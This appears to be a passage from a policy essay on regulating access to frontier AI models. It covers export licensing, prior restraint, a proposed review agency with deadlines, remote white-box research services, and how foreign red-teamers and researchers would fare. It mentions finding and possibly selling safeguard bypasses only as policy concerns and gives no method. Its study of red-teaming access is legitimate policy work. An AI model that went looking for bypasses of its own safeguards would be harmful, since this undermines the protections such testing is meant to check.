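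An advantage of Vagle's approach is that the government need not guess what a court will decide. If Commerce licensed weights under a vague national-security standard and the Supreme Court later held that weights were speech, the whole scheme could be struck down. The prior-restraint test in Bernstein's case suggests that a safer scheme would need clear criteria, a short deadline, prompt review by a judge and perhaps a requirement that the government go to court itself. Anyone, including a student with a fine-tuned model, could apply without first joining an approved organization.

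The hardest choice would be what to do when officials miss the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as permission, an overworked office could let out a dangerous model that nobody could recall. Treating it as refusal would let officials block publication by doing nothing, as the State Department did for a time with the MIT Press book. A judge could extend the deadline in a serious case, but only if the government had begun to explain the danger.

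Papers should be safer than weights under either rule. Mark and Scher favor licensing the release of dangerous models and classifying some AI research. But they expect courts to presume classification unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think a license for releasing models would probably survive if Congress authorized it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, similarly sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open weights after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

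None of these measures would restore foreign testers' access to a closed, hosted model, because neither the developer nor a tester who sends prompts to the model is publishing its weights.

### A statute with deadlines

Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models, with CAISI as its technical core, and give the government a separate, narrow power to restrict a model in an emergency. Researchers would get no special exemption, but they would benefit because the government would have to justify its orders.

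The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. If someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish an unclassified version of its conclusions. The agency would also have to give the company a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result.

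The deadlines alone might not have restored access any sooner in June. Amazon first called officials on June 11, so a 72-hour review could have ended on June 14. If the 30 days ran from a temporary order issued that day, the order could have lasted until mid-July, much longer than the 18 days of actual controls. Rasser's range of remedies would have mattered more. A narrow bypass would require a repair and monitoring, and a moderate increase in the risk of misuse might lead to narrower access and more logging. The agency would temporarily restrict a model only if the model had a high-risk ability that people could reach by bypassing its safeguards, or posed an acute threat.

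Others want similar limits. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. He notes that days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, provided that outside experts assessed the danger and the law guarded against political favoritism.

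A statute would not settle how to measure a model's risks. Criticizing another proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that there were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even cyber and biological capability. That framework attached legal duties to "severe risk" without defining it. If Congress did the same, a company might get a written decision on time and still not know what would satisfy the agency.

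The new agency would also need far more staff. Rasser estimates that CAISI has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He still thinks a 72-hour review is realistic because the agency would be checking one claim against tests it had already run. That seems reasonable for a bypass that anyone can reproduce with a prompt, but less so for an attack that takes days.

Critics fear that the companies would capture the agency, especially if it accredited the outside evaluators. Rasser answers that the June process was worse, since a competitor's private report led to an order with no independent check. He also proposes that the agency be publicly funded and that several accredited evaluators compete. Accreditation would still favor groups large enough to go through it, and accredited groups might hesitate to criticize the agency that decides whether they keep their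 status.

### Experiments on a trusted host

The fifth approach is to offer closed models through a remote service like NDIF's, which would let outsiders study a model's internal workings without holding its weights. The host could automatically approve experiments that return only averages and have a person review requests for raw activations in bulk. Routine experiments might start within minutes, whatever the researcher's nationality.

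A rule limited to weights, like the one BIS wrote in 2025, would probably not affect such a service, but a letter like the one in June would probably prevent foreign researchers from using it.

The choice of host involves a conflict between independence and security. If the developer runs the service, it sees every experiment in advance and can refuse those that might embarrass it. An independent host would need its own copy of the weights, which creates another opportunity for theft. One compromise is to leave the weights with the developer but let an outside panel decide who may use the service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* lists "deep access" and "independent access review" as separate protections that a company can offer. A developer that offers deep access without independent review still decides who can study its model. An auditor could also check periodically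 that the host is running the model it claims to be running.

### Three researchers under another order

Suppose Commerce again required a license for every foreign person who used a new hosted model. A German freelancer in Berlin looks for safeguard bypasses from an ordinary account. A Chinese doctoral student in California on a student visa studies activations. An evaluator at UK AISI in London tests models before release. The table assumes that the government has adopted each proposal and extended any exception to cover the use of hosted models.

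| Proposal | Red-teamer in Berlin | Doctoral student in California | Government evaluator in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| License exception for evaluation | Only through an approved organization | Probably excluded by nationality | Yes, if the US government approves UK AISI |
| Vetting | No employer to run the checks | Possible through the university, but a license may still be necessary | Yes, if US officials accept a British clearance |
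| Speech safeguards for weights | Help only with open-weight models | Help with open-weight models, including the student's own | Help only with open-weight models |
| Statute with deadlines | No access during an order, but known reasons and an end date | The same | The same, unless the agency uses UK AISI's tests |
| Remote white-box access | Little help in testing filters that sit outside the model | Probably the best option, if the order allows it | Useful, but no substitute for testing the whole product |

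The London evaluator does best under these exemptions. The EAR already have an exception, License Exception GOV, for sharing some controlled technology with foreign agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense and counterproliferation. The ITAR rule on foreign employees accepts security clearances from the employees' own governments. But UK AISI lost early access to new models in September after an informal White House request, and an exception to a license requirement does not protect against such a request. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments under it. A statute would help the evaluator only if Congress also made officials put such requests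 in writing and let someone challenge them.

A Canadian student in the same Californian laboratory would have a much easier time than the Chinese one. The security argument for the difference is that the Chinese government can pressure even an honest student or the student's family. The harm to research is also considerable. Just Security's article on vetting cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degrees in China. Some have since become American citizens or permanent residents, so the rules on foreign persons don't affect them.

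The Berlin freelancer is the easiest to overlook. When Lutnick partially lifted the Mythos 5 controls, he did so only for approved institutions and employees, which would not have helped a freelancer. Someone working alone would also struggle to meet conditions such as stored records and audits, which can be routine for a government institute.

Needing approval is a problem even for researchers who get it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers feared losing their accounts over good-faith testing. If researchers also needed government approval, an official or a developer could shut out a critic by letting an approval expire, without giving a reason.

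Officials have reason to be cautious about freelance testers, too. A foreign agent can pose as an independent tester far more easily than as a British civil servant, and a tester who finds a serious bypass might sell it. These risks are greatest when the tester gets a model with its safeguards off, and smaller when a developer lets a few freelancers attack a repaired model in a logged environment before re-releasing it. In June, this kind of test could have given Anthropic and CAISI an outside check on the new classifier without reopening Fable 5 to everyone.

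A researcher in Beijing would still have almost no way to access a controlled American model. Speech safeguards might keep new open-weight models available there, but none of the likely exceptions would cover testing hosted models. A researcher there who had found a serious flaw in Fable 5 before the order could report it but could not lawfully check whether the repair worked.
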